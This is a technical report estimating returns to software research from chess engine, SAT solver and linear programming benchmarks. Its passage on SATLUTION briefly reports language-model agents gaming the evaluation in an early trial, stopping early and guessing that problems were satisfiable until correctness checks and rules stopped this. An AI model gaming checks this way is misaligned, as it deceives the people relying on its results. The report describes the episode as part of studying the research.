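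The number of tests therefore mostly measures donated computing rather than programmers' hours. It partly reflects labour, since someone has to write each change, but one programmer can submit many variations on the same idea. If programmers' hours grew by less than 23% a year, an r measured against labour alone would be higher than 0.825. If the computing used per test also grew, total computing grew faster than the number of tests, and an r measured against computing would be lower. Chess is the only one of the five fields in which Erdil and colleagues count something other than authors, and it gives their lowest estimate.

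The count of Fishtest tests leaves out some of the research that improved Stockfish. NNUE came from computer shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and its inventor, Yu Nasu, suggested three more techniques that had worked there, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Stockfish's networks also learn from positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, a separate engine with a larger neural network. According to the release notes, Stockfish 18 was trained on more than 100 billion of these positions and Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions. The count excludes the computing that produced the scores and the work that went into Leela. If these outside inputs grew faster than the number of tests, r is too high.

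People may also lend more machines when the engine is improving quickly, which would increase the number of tests. The fit does not correct for this.

### Playing old engines against new ones

Old versions of chess engines still run, so anyone can check the efficiency gains without converting ratings. Christiano divided progress in chess into better software, bigger computers, and software that makes better use of bigger computers. He proposed a test in two directions to separate the third from the first two.

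Researchers could measure software progress at two scales of hardware. They would run an old engine on the hardware of its time and measure how much computing a new engine needs to match it. They would then run the new engine on modern hardware and measure how much computing the old engine needs to match it. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine needs 1% of the old hardware, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. The software would then be 100 times more efficient at the old scale and 10,000 times at the new one, and the difference would be adaptation to bigger machines. This matters for the threshold of one because the simple model holds the stock of computers fixed, so gains that appear only when computers get bigger should not count.

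*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* also lists ways the test could mislead. Few people still try to write the best possible engine for a tiny computer, so the match on old hardware would understate how much better the software could be. Opening books, tables of solved endgames and learned rules can contain the results of enormous calculations on modern machines, which could make human research look more productive than it is. Christiano wanted to leave them out where possible, and had imagined using a version of Stockfish from before NNUE, which is a learned rule.

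In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the LessWrong user hippke tried the half of the test that gives an old engine more computing. hippke planned to match Stockfish against Rebel 6.0, a 1990s engine by one of the leading chess programmers of the time. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the result can't be used to measure how much stronger it was. Based on published ratings, Rebel could expect about one draw in 2,199 games.

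hippke then matched Stockfish 3, from 2013, against Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to draw level, with an uncertainty of 30 to 35 times. Good home processors had become about eight times faster over the same period. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing closed 189 points of the gap. hippke compared this with two measures of the total gap, 379 points in a public rating list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests, and concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of progress and software 50% to 70%.

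This calculation probably understates software's share. The 631 points come from games between versions on equal machines, so they exclude hardware gains. Faster processors added another 189 points, so software supplied 77% of the 820-point total. Counting doublings of computation instead avoids the rating scale. Software's 32-fold gain is five doublings and hardware's eightfold gain is three, so software supplied about 62%.

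The measurements do not fit together perfectly either. An eightfold increase in computing closed 189 points, so the last fourfold increase would have had to close the remaining 442 points of the larger gap, although each further increase usually adds fewer points. The smaller gap of 379 fits better, but still not well. hippke had time only for games of 30 seconds or less.

The 631-point figure is higher than the rating list's 379 because it comes from self-play. An earlier version of an engine plays similarly and has similar weaknesses, so a small improvement can win more games against it than against unrelated engines. This affects r if the progress and the conversion to doublings come from different kinds of games. The project measures progress by playing Stockfish against earlier versions of itself, and its speedup tests also use Stockfish on both sides, so some of the inflation cancels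 out. Using 379 points with the same conversion would cut the number of doublings by 40% and lower r to about 0.5.

For a gain of 631 points, the formula predicts an efficiency gain of about 82-fold, or 6.4 doublings, whereas hippke measured 32-fold, or five doublings. For Stockfish 14 to 17, the formula predicts 1.7 doublings, but the matches gave four. The formula therefore seems to overstate the progress before 2021 and understate it afterwards, although the totals are similar, at about eight doublings predicted and nine measured. The comparison is rough, since hippke's games were shorter, but it also suggests that the fitted beta is too high.

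The matches between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 are also a small version of Christiano's two-way test, although the developers did not design them as one. Stockfish 17 with 10 seconds per side played about evenly with Stockfish 14 with 60 seconds, so the new software is six times more efficient if Stockfish 14 at 60 seconds is the reference. If the reference is Stockfish 17 at 60 seconds, Stockfish 14 needs about 960 seconds to match it, which makes the new software 16 times more efficient. These ratios equal 2.6 and 4 doublings, so using the second reference instead of the first raises the measured progress, and any r based on it, by about half. The difference is the adaptation to more computing that Christiano wanted to isolate, and it is already large after a little over three years.

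Hardware's share of progress also depends on the speed of the reference computer. Doubling the speed might add 300 Elo points on a very slow computer but perhaps 30 on a very fast one, so the same improvement in processors can appear to account for most of the progress or very little of it.

An older survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), found a similar division between hardware and software using much cruder data. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and progress had been smooth from year to year since the 1960s, except in the last five years covered. Hardware probably accounted for about half of the improvement, which leaves around 25 points a year from software, though the estimates of hardware's effect were very noisy. Stockfish gained about 47 points a year between 2013 and 2021 on the public rating list, so its software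 seems to have improved faster than the historical average. Grace could not calculate returns to research, because the effort behind an engine was much harder to measure than its strength.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Stockfish has kept improving since Erdil and colleagues collected their data, but in smaller steps. The table below gives the gains its developers announced for each release. These are the largest gains they found, so typical gains are probably smaller.

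| Release | Date | Announced gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | Up to 46 points over Stockfish 16 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | March 2025 | Up to 20 points over Stockfish 17 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | Up to 46 points over Stockfish 17 |
| Stockfish 19 | Later in 2026 | Up to 44 points over Stockfish 18 |

The Computer Chess Index shows smaller gains from Stockfish 17 to Stockfish 18, of 31, 10 and 27 points at its three time limits. Progress was also uneven. In a 2025 forum thread, *Stockfish 5 months progress?*, Uski reported that a 400-game match between version 17.1 and the development version from five months later ended almost exactly level. Another member replied that 400 games were too few to detect a small gain, but Uski pointed to two larger tests that agreed with the result. The gains in Stockfish 18 came partly from a new network design that takes account of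 which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19 introduced another new design, which adds information about pairs of pawns.

Version 18 gained 46 points over version 17 in 17 months. If a doubling adds 99 points, that gain is about half a doubling, roughly half the earlier average pace. If a doubling adds 41 points, as in the matches between versions 14 and 17, the gain is 1.1 doublings, and progress has been at least as fast as before.

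## SAT solving: competitions and reruns of old solvers

SAT is short for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once. Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Anna, Ben and Carla, and has three rules:

- At least one of Anna and Ben must come.
- If Anna comes, Carla must come.
- Ben and Carla must not both come.

Each guest is a variable that is either true or false, so there are eight possible guest lists. Two of them obey every rule (Anna and Carla, or Ben alone), so the problem is satisfiable. If the host adds that Anna won't come without Ben, and that at least one of Anna and Carla must come, no list works and the problem is unsatisfiable.

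Engineers use SAT solvers to check the designs of chips and programs. The variables might stand for the signals in a circuit, and the conditions might describe a circuit that gives a wrong answer. A solution then reveals a bug, and a proof that no solution exists shows that the design doesn't have that fault. Solvers can't try every combination, because 300 variables have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. No known method is fast on every SAT problem, so progress consists of finding methods that work well on the problems people actually have, and it varies greatly from one problem to the next.

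### Learning from conflicts

A solver guesses the value of one variable and works out what follows. Given the host's five rules, it might guess that Anna comes. Carla must then come, and so must Ben, which breaks the rule against inviting Ben and Carla together. Solvers of the early 1990s then undid the latest guess and tried the opposite. This method is called DPLL, after its inventors' initials.

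Conflict-driven clause learning, which took over in the late 1990s, also works out why the guesses failed and adds the reason to the problem as a new rule (a "clause"). Here the new rule is that Anna can't come. In a large problem, the solver may have made 50 guesses before it fails, but only the third and the seventeenth caused the conflict. The new rule forbids making those two guesses together, which removes a quarter of all combinations. A DPLL solver could run into the same conflict again for every setting of the other 48 guesses.

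The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote a DPLL solver and a clause-learning solver in the same style, without special tricks. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran both on 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each problem on a 2019 computer. The DPLL solver solved 4 problems and the clause-learning solver solved 98. When a preprocessor simplified the problems beforehand, they solved 45 and 104.

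### The competition and its changing problems

Researchers have held a SAT competition every year or two since 2002. The organisers run all entrants on the same machines and the same problems, called instances. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* sets out the rules for 2026. Solvers in the main track work sequentially, with up to 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory for each of 300 to 600 instances. A solver that finds an instance satisfiable must supply a solution, and one that finds it unsatisfiable must supply a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers rank solvers by PAR-2, a score that adds up the running times and counts each unsolved instance as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit.

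The competition's instances change each year, and entrants contribute new ones. This discourages developers from tuning solvers to old instances, but it makes the results a poor long-run record. The winner of the main track solved 327 instances in 2025 and 276 in 2026. The drop does not mean that solvers became worse, because the two years used different instances.

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, avoided this problem by running 25 past winners and other historic solvers on identical machines. They used the instances from seven competitions and kept the results for each competition separate. The table below shows how many instances four of these solvers solved.

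| Instances from | Number | MiniSat (2008) | Glucose (2012) | CaDiCaL (2019) | Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 67 | 71 | 76 | 80 |
| 2011 | 300 | 193 | 213 | 229 | 249 |
| 2019 | 400 | 178 | 184 | 231 | 256 |
| 2020 | 400 | 112 | 139 | 228 | 277 |
| 2021 | 400 | 184 | 193 | 256 | 290 |
| 2022 | 400 | 190 | 201 | 266 | 281 |

The newest solver solved only 19% more of the 2002 instances than MiniSat, but about two and a half times as many of the 2020 instances. The old set is a weak test because few of its problems are still hard. The newer sets probably favour newer solvers, whose developers were working on similar problems.

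Biere and colleagues built this collection to answer a claim by the SAT researchers Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva that there had been no major breakthrough in performance for close to two decades. The reruns in the collection show steady gains on every set. These gains came in many small steps, which is compatible with the absence of a major breakthrough.

Neither the number of solved instances nor PAR-2 measures software efficiency in the sense needed for r. PAR-2 understates the largest gains because it counts an unsolved instance as 10,000 seconds, even if MiniSat would have needed a century to solve it. On the 2022 instances, MiniSat's average PAR-2 time works out at about 5,800 seconds and the 2022 solver's at about 3,600, a ratio of only 1.6 after 14 years.

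### The time-leap experiment

Fichte and colleagues compared software and hardware more directly by running new solvers on an old computer and old solvers on a new one, much like the two-way test Christiano proposed for chess. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999. The new one, from 2019, had a Xeon processor that ran at up to 3 GHz.

They needed problems that were neither trivial for the new solvers nor impossible for the old ones. A set from the early 1990s was too easy, since the modern solver Glucose finished almost all of it in under a second per instance. Many recent competition problems were too big for the old computer. They chose 200 instances that other researchers had sampled from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, and limited each to 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory.

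The table below shows how many of the 200 instances each solver finished. The "best of three" rows count an instance if any solver in the group finished it.

| Solver | Year | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Best of the three old solvers | | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
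| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Best of the three new solvers | | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer finished 94 instances on average, and old solvers on the new computer finished 80. The new software won eight of the nine pairings of a new solver with an old one. But counting every instance that at least one solver in a group finished, both groups reached 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner, and that progress in algorithms had been at least as important as progress in hardware.

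The comparison depends on the choice of solvers. Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve only three more instances, but let siege solve 56 more. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, did worse on the old computer than the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily to modern machines. The old group was also limited to solvers that still run. The source code of siege seems to be lost, and the program file for BerkMin, another strong solver of the time, would not run on a modern system. Fichte and colleagues left out three other old solvers, the best of which finished fewer than 20 instances even on the new computer. A weaker old group would have made software progress look larger.

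Software and hardware improvements also reinforced each other. The old solvers finished 87 instances on the old computer. Better software alone added 37, as did better hardware alone, but the two together added 111. The software gain was therefore twice as large on the new computer, at 74 instances. As in chess, some of the progress came from making better use of bigger machines.

### From a tie to an r of 3.5

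Erdil and colleagues needed a rate of efficiency growth, which a count of solved instances does not provide. They started from the statement by Fichte and colleagues that algorithms had "at least as much impact" as hardware. By Moore's law, hardware efficiency doubles about every two years, so they used the same doubling time for SAT software from 1997 to 2018, which implies a gain of about 1,400 times over those 21 years.

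They measured research input as the number of authors whose papers have the satisfiability label, and the growth-rate ratio came to 4.17. A doubling every two years is continuous growth of about 35% a year, so the author count must have grown by about 8.3% a year, or nearly sixfold over the period.

They updated their broad prior using only this growth rate and got a median r of 3.54, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 6.90. Unlike their ranges for other software, this range lies entirely above 1. The median for lambda was an implausible 2.14, but its 90% range of 0.39 to 11.3 includes more sensible values.

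The tie at 124 instances supports part of this derivation. The old solvers needed the 2019 computer to finish as many instances in the time allowed as the new solvers finished on the 1999 computer, so the new software saved roughly as much computation as the newer computer supplied.

Moore's law is the weaker part, because it describes the number of transistors on a chip, and modern chips spend many of them on extra processor cores, which the sequential solvers in this experiment could not use. The clock speed rose only 6.4-fold between the two computers. The newer processor also does more work in each clock cycle and has larger caches, but it would have to do about 160 times as much work per cycle to run a solver 1,000 times faster. If the true speedup was 50-fold, software efficiency grew by about 20% a year and the ratio is 2.4. If only the clock speed mattered, the ratio is 1.1.

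SAT researchers also need computing power to test their ideas on hundreds of instances. If their computers improved at the same rate as the two in the experiment, and they didn't buy more of them, research compute grew as fast as software efficiency. In that case, r measured against compute alone would be about one, whatever the speedup was. If they also bought more computers, r would be lower.

### Times on repeated problems

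The SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 reused some of their industrial and handcrafted instances. Grace compared the fastest time any solver achieved on each reused instance in consecutive competitions, which gave 189 comparisons. The average gives every instance equal weight, so a few very slow ones can't dominate it.

The summary of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* reports that performance rose by 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. If research input grew by 8.3% a year, the growth-rate ratio is only about 0.6 to 1.7. The paper's detailed results show faster progress. The table below converts them into continuous yearly growth and divides by the same 8.3%. For random instances, which are new each time, Grace compared the 25th and 75th percentiles of the best times for each type of problem.

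| Problems | Competitions | Time needed, relative to two years earlier | Yearly growth in speed | Ratio to author growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted | 2007 to 2009 | 0.75 | 14% | 1.7 |
| Industrial and handcrafted | 2009 to 2011 | 0.41 | 45% | 5.4 |
| Industrial and handcrafted | Both periods | 0.65 | 22% | 2.6 |
| Random, 25th percentile | Both periods | 0.78 | 12% | 1.5 |
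| Random, 75th percentile | Both periods | 0.51 | 34% | 4.1 |

The results for random instances vary even more for single periods, from 6% a year at the 25th percentile in 2007–2009 to 60% at the 75th percentile in 2009–2011. These would give ratios of 0.7 and 7.2. The author growth of 8.3% is an average over 21 years, and the rate between 2007 and 2011 may have been different.

Some features of Grace's method make progress look too slow. It averages only over problems that some solver finished in both competitions, so it leaves out those that became solvable in between. As Grace notes, it also gives too much weight to problems that solvers happened to finish unusually quickly the first time. Other factors make progress look too fast. Developers could tune their solvers to the published problems, though progress was no slower on the random ones, which nobody could see in advance. The 2011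 competition used newer processors with larger caches and more memory, so hardware explains part of the improvement after 2009. Grace thought the hardware effect was too small to explain most of the difference between the two periods.

Solving times also fell faster on harder problems. Industrial and handcrafted instances that had taken less than a second needed 9% less time each year, while those that had taken more than 100 seconds needed 24% less. The corresponding growth-rate ratios are about 1.1 and 3.3. The ratio for SAT research would therefore be close to the threshold of one on a benchmark of easy problems and well above it on a benchmark of hard ones.

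Grace also reproduced a table of solving times from Marques-Silva, who had chosen the problems to illustrate how quickly solvers had improved. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. This 180,000-fold gain in seven years would imply a ratio of about 21. Most of the gain came between 1994 and 1996, when clause learning arrived. Another problem in the table remained unsolved throughout, so it shows no measurable progress. It is unclear what hardware produced these times. The table shows how much one good idea can speed up solving a suitable problem, but not the average rate of progress.

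Neither headline figure represents the field well. The two-year doubling covers the right period and includes problems that became solvable, but it counts as software progress some hardware gains that a sequential solver probably never received. The 5% to 15% comes from measured solving times, but it covers only four years, and Grace's own tables point to faster progress. The 22% a year for industrial and handcrafted problems is the better single number, since those problems are closest to practical use. Over 20 years, that rate would give a 74-fold gain. This would match the time-leap result if the 2019 computer ran a solver about 74 times as fast as the 1999 one, which would mean doing about 12 times as much work per clock cycle. That is easier to believe than 160 times as much. The 22% rate would put the growth-rate ratio at about 2.6, with a range from a little above one to about four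 for different kinds of problems.

These are ratios to the number of authors, and the label used to count them covers people who study the theory of satisfiability as well as those who build solvers. The builders seem to be a much smaller group. In 2024, Kissat, a solver by Armin Biere's team, won all three gold medals in the main track, and the runners-up descended from earlier versions of it, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. If the number of builders grew more slowly than the number of authors, the r for solver building is higher than these figures suggest.

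### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 competition comes close to measuring one year of progress on the same instances. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain in *CaDiCaL, Gimsatul, IsaSAT and Kissat Entering the SAT Competition 2025* that they submitted essentially the same Kissat as in 2024 and spent their effort on another solver. Their entry Kissat-public came second in the main track with 321 solved instances, behind AE-Kissat-MAB with 327. If Kissat-public was that version, a year of work by everyone else added six solved instances.

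The gap between the same two solvers is much larger on satisfiable instances alone. Results from SAT Competition give the winner an average PAR-2 time of 716 seconds on these, against 1,397 for Kissat-public. The winner was slightly worse on unsatisfiable instances. Depending on the instances used, measured progress that year could range from almost none to nearly a doubling.

The main-track winner of 2026 combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool for symmetry breaking. Many problems contain interchangeable parts, such as identical machines in a factory schedule, and symmetry breaking stops the solver from exploring arrangements that differ only in which of these parts is used where. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a German research group that enters the competition, also shows that extra computing adds few solved instances. The sequential winner solved 276 instances in up to 5,000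 seconds each. The group's solver, Mallob, solved 301 using 800 processor cores for up to 200 seconds per instance. If both faced the same instances, up to 32 times the computation solved only 25 more, although parallel solvers waste some of their computing. A gain of ten or twenty instances from better software can therefore represent a large saving in computation.

Better methods for judging solvers may be hard to find. Participants at a Dagstuhl seminar on automated reasoning agreed that no universal method guarantees robust, fair and durable competitions and benchmarks, and that good practice depends on a competition's purpose.

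### Solvers written by language models

Language models have begun to do some of this research. Sun and colleagues built AutoSAT, in which language models write the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that guide a solver's choices. It beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 sets of problems and Kissat on 4. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) also studies this approach.

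Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let language-model agents rewrite whole solvers, each tens of thousands of lines long. Their system, SATLUTION, began with five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one agent planned changes and another wrote the code. Automatic checks rejected versions that crashed or gave wrong answers, and the rest ran on all 400 instances from 2024, which took about an hour on 800 computing nodes. The results guided the next cycle.

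After 70 cycles, Yu and colleagues tested the best versions on the 2025 instances, which the agents had never used. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344, compared with 334 for the human-designed winner of 2025 and 331 for Kissat-public. On Yu and colleagues' machines, the competition's two leaders did slightly better than in the official results, but the top three official entrants ranked in the same order. If Kissat-public is a fair stand-in for the best solver of 2024, the agents improved on that solver by 16 instances, while the best human entrant of 2025 improved on it by 3.

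Yu and colleagues, who describe their own knowledge of solver design as limited, still wrote the initial rules for the agents, the correctness checks and the evaluation program. The rules made a large difference. In an early trial of 20 cycles without the rules, 7 cycles failed and 8 produced much worse solvers. In that period, agents tried tricks such as stopping early and guessing that a problem was satisfiable.

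The agents' progress also depended on the score they were given. While they were mainly trying to solve more instances, they improved on unsatisfiable problems. When Yu and colleagues later added PAR-2 to the feedback, the agents concentrated on solving satisfiable problems faster. Measuring progress on only one kind of problem would have shown a slowdown or speed-up caused by the change of target.

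These results show that AI systems can contribute research input in this field, but they do not provide an estimate of r. Progress was rapid in the first 5 to 10 cycles, partly because the agents combined the strengths of the five original solvers, and then slowed. Constant effort leads to such a slowdown whether r is 0.5 or 3. The early gains also drew on ideas that people had developed over decades, and the number of cycles does not include that earlier effort. Estimating r would require repeated runs with different amounts of agent effort and a measure of how much computation each resulting solver saves.

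Work like this also makes the author count a worse measure of research input. Seventy hour-long evaluation runs on 800 nodes use about 56,000 node-hours, which the count would leave out. If agents do a growing share of solver research, efficiency will rise faster than the number of authors, and a ratio based on authors will overstate r. The 2026 competition put AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers into separate sub-tracks and barred them from the regular prizes, which may help distinguish human progress in later results.

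## Linear programming: two decades of solver benchmarks

A linear program is a problem of sharing out limited resources in which every gain and every limit is proportional to the amounts involved. Suppose a workshop makes tables and cabinets. Each table earns £500 and takes six hours of carpentry and one hour of painting. Each cabinet earns £400 and takes four hours of carpentry and two of painting. The workshop has 24 hours of carpentry and six of painting each week. With x tables and y cabinets, the problem is

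maximise 500x + 400y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The best plan is to make three tables and one and a half cabinets a week, which earns £2,100. The half-finished cabinet waits until the following week. Oil companies were the main early users of linear programming. Solvers now routinely handle problems with millions of variables.

### Three families of method

The limits enclose a region with straight edges, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the next one earns more. In the workshop, it could go from making nothing to four tables (£2,000), and then to the best plan, where it would stop because the other neighbouring corner, three cabinets, earns only £1,200. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that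 the first substantial use of the method, on a diet problem with 77 variables, took 120 person-days of calculation.

Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the middle of the region. They add a penalty that rises steeply near the edges, step towards the best point, weaken the penalty and repeat. They usually need far fewer steps than simplex, but each step requires solving a large system of equations. They became practical after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar. They stop near a corner instead of on it, so commercial solvers add a final stage, called crossover, that uses simplex-like steps to reach the corner.

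First-order methods improve the plan in many small steps, correcting it when it breaks a limit. Each step mainly requires multiplying the table of coefficients by a list of numbers, which takes little computation and can be divided among thousands of processors. However, a very precise answer can take an enormous number of steps.

### When the answer must be whole numbers

If the workshop has to finish everything it starts each week, x and y must be whole numbers. A problem in which some or all variables must be whole numbers is called a mixed-integer program. Rounding the earlier answer down gives three tables and one cabinet, which earn £1,900, but four tables and no cabinets earn £2,000.

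The standard method, branch and bound, finds this by solving a series of ordinary linear programs. The first gives one and a half cabinets, so the solver splits the problem into a case with at most one cabinet and a case with at least two. The best plan with at least two cabinets earns £1,800. The best plan with at most one earns £2,067 but includes three and a third tables, so the solver splits that case again. Allowing at most three tables gives £1,900, and requiring at least four gives £2,000. No remaining case can do better, so the search ends after five linear programs.

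The number of cases can grow exponentially with problem size, and much of the progress in mixed-integer software has come from avoiding them. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) gives an extreme example: maximise x + y, where x and y can be any integers and 2x + 2y is at most 1. Branch and bound never finishes, because x can increase forever while y decreases. But x + y must be an integer no greater than one half, so its maximum is zero. Making this deduction before searching gives a solver an infinite speedup on this problem but no speedup on most others.

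### Old and new solvers on the same computer

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared solvers from 2000–2003 with solvers from 2017–2020. The old solvers were CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK, and the new ones were later versions of these three plus Gurobi and COPT. MOSEK and COPT were tested only on the linear programs. All solvers ran with default settings on the same eight-core desktop computer. For each problem, Koch and colleagues compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one, because a user with access to several solvers would want the best of them.

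| | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tested | 60 | 339 |
| Solved by both groups within 24 hours | 56 | 105 |
| Average speedup from software | 9 times | 50 times |
| Average speedup from hardware | 20 times | 20 times |
| Combined speedup | 180 times | 1,000 times |

To measure the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues ran the 2000 version of CPLEX on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the new computer. An interior-point method ran 21 times faster on the new computer, on average over 33 problems (range 16 to nearly 47). A simplex method for network problems ran 20 times faster, but about half that when the new computer's other cores were busy.

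A 20-fold gain over two decades is a doubling about every 4.6 years, far slower than the doubling every two years that Erdil and colleagues assumed for SAT solvers on the basis of Moore's law. The new computer did four to five times as much work per clock cycle as the Pentium III. If that also held for the two computers in the SAT time-leap experiment, the newer one ran a solver about 25 to 30 times as fast, and the growth-rate ratio for SAT would be about 2 instead of 4.17.

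The ninefold software gain for linear programs comes partly from hardware. The new solvers could use all eight cores, while the old ones mostly used one, and Koch and colleagues kept the best result. They also report that many individual algorithms did not get faster, and that the gain often came from a different method becoming the fastest. They describe theoretical progress since 2001 as quite limited.

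The benchmark problems probably favour the new solvers, since people tend to collect problems that were hard for earlier software. Developers have also tuned their programs to the public collections.

### From a ninefold gain to an r of 1.08

A ninefold gain over 20 years is continuous growth of ln 9 / 20, or about 11% a year. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting authors whose papers carry the label "linear programming". Their ratio of output growth to input growth is 1.51, which implies that the number of authors grew by about 7.3% a year, or slightly more than fourfold over the period.

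The Bayesian update on this one growth rate gives a median r of 1.08, with a 90% range of 0.25 to 3.10. The data narrowed the range considerably but hardly moved the median, which was 1 in the prior, so the estimate is close to the threshold partly because of the prior. The growth-rate ratio lies at the 75th percentile of the resulting distribution.

The ratio also depends a little on the dates. Erdil and colleagues assign the gain to 1998–2018, but the solvers came out between 2000 and 2020. If the typical gap between old and new solvers was 17 years, efficiency grew by about 13% a year and the ratio is 1.8.

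### How to count problems the old solvers could not solve

Erdil and colleagues did not estimate r for mixed-integer programs. If the research input grew at the same 7.3% a year, the 50-fold gain (about 20% a year) would give a ratio of 2.7. That gain covers only problems that both the old and new solvers solved. The MIPLIB 2017 benchmark contains 240 public mixed-integer problems, and none of the old solvers could solve 149 of them within a day on the modern computer. The new solvers, as a group, averaged 104 seconds on those 149.

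Koch and colleagues show how much the result depends on how these failures are treated. The table below lists their speedups and the ratio each would imply. Every row except the first uses only MIPLIB 2017.

| Problems and scoring | Measured speedup | Yearly growth | Ratio to 7.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only problems that both groups solved | 50 | 20% | 2.7 |
| One-hour limit, failures count as one hour | 37 | 18% | 2.5 |
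| 24-hour limit, failures count as 24 hours | 335 | 29% | 4.0 |
| 24-hour limit, failures count as 10 times that | 1,647 | 37% | 5.1 |
| 24-hour limit, failures count as 100 times that | 8,125 | 45% | 6.2 |

They think it is sounder to report the 50-fold speedup and the share of newly solvable problems separately. But the law of motion requires a single number for efficiency, and no row in the table is clearly the right one to use. The figure of 2.7 is a reasonable low estimate because it leaves out the problems on which software improved most.

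Two accounts of CPLEX's speedup between 1991 and 2007 differ even more. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that found an average speedup of 67.9 times between version 1.2 and version 11.0. Bixby gives 29,530 times for the same versions, with the same 30,000-second time limit and apparently the same 1,852 problems. The corresponding growth-rate ratios would be 3.6 and 8.8.

Bixby's figure is the product of the speedups from each version to the next. This product can exceed the speedup found by comparing the first and last versions directly if the set of test problems changes at each step. Suppose one upgrade makes problem P 100 times faster to solve while neither version can solve problem Q, and the next makes Q 100 times faster when P is already too easy to time. If testers leave out the uninformative problem at each step, the product is 100 × 100, or 10,000, though each problem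 became only 100 times faster to solve. Bixby doesn't say whether this explains the gap.

Bixby continues the chain through later versions of Gurobi and reaches a software gain of over 1.3 million times since 1991, or 1.8 times a year. The 2017 slides give a 17.6-fold improvement from Gurobi 1.0 to 6.0, whereas an earlier version, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015), gives 27.6-fold.

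These figures also come from someone with a stake in the result, since Bixby co-founded CPLEX and gave the talks on behalf of Gurobi. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) raises the same concern about a 21-year series for which the head of Gurobi designed the benchmark and did the analysis. It adds that the time limit probably made the older solvers look better than they were, in which case the series underestimates the improvement.

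### Faster progress before 2004

Linear programming solvers improved much faster in the 1990s than in the period that Koch and colleagues studied. Bixby reports that CPLEX became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004 through software alone, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. The 1988 version took 29.8 days to solve a production-planning problem with 1.6 million variables on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59 seconds.

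The table below divides each period's growth by 7.3% a year, the rate at which the number of authors grew from 1998 to 2018. The ratios are only illustrative, because the number of authors may have grown at a different rate outside those years. The figures for the years since 2004 come from Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*.

| Period | Software speedup for linear programs | Yearly growth | Illustrative ratio |
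|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 2004 | 3,300 times | 51% | 7 |
| 2004 to about 2015 | No significant improvement | About 0% | About 0 |
| About 2015 to 2022 | About 3 times (simplex, large problems) | 16% | 2.2 |
| About 2001 to 2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 9 times | 11% | 1.5 |

The 3,300-fold speedup is generous because it compares the simplex method of 1988 with the fastest of three methods for each problem in 2004, and leaves out the time needed to find out which is fastest. Gains in this period also depended on problem size. Koch and colleagues cite an earlier study of 677 problems that found an average speedup of 2.3-fold between 1997 and 2001, but more than 20-fold for problems with over 500,000 constraints. Even so, a change of benchmark does not easily explain the standstill from 2004 to 2015.

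### Falling returns, or a change in the research

The law of motion predicts a slowdown when a field starts out growing faster than its steady rate, so the drop in the ratio doesn't by itself mean that r fell. But the law with a fixed r fits this record badly. If lambda is 1, the number of authors grew by 7.3% a year throughout, and software efficiency rose 3,300-fold between 1988 and 2004 and ninefold between 2001 and 2020, the solved equation gives an r of about 1.2 but implies that solvers became about 50 times faster in the first year. Solving time for the production-planning problem instead improved by about 70% a year until 1997 and at a similar rate until 2003.

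Progress seems to have come in waves. According to Bixby, people in the mid-1980s thought that linear programming software was mature. Karmarkar's interior-point method then revived interest in the subject, including the simplex method. Developers improved the dual simplex method, a variant that starts from a plan that breaks some constraints and works towards one that meets them all. It now rivals interior-point methods in speed. When the ideas behind a wave run out, returns appear to fall until someone starts another.

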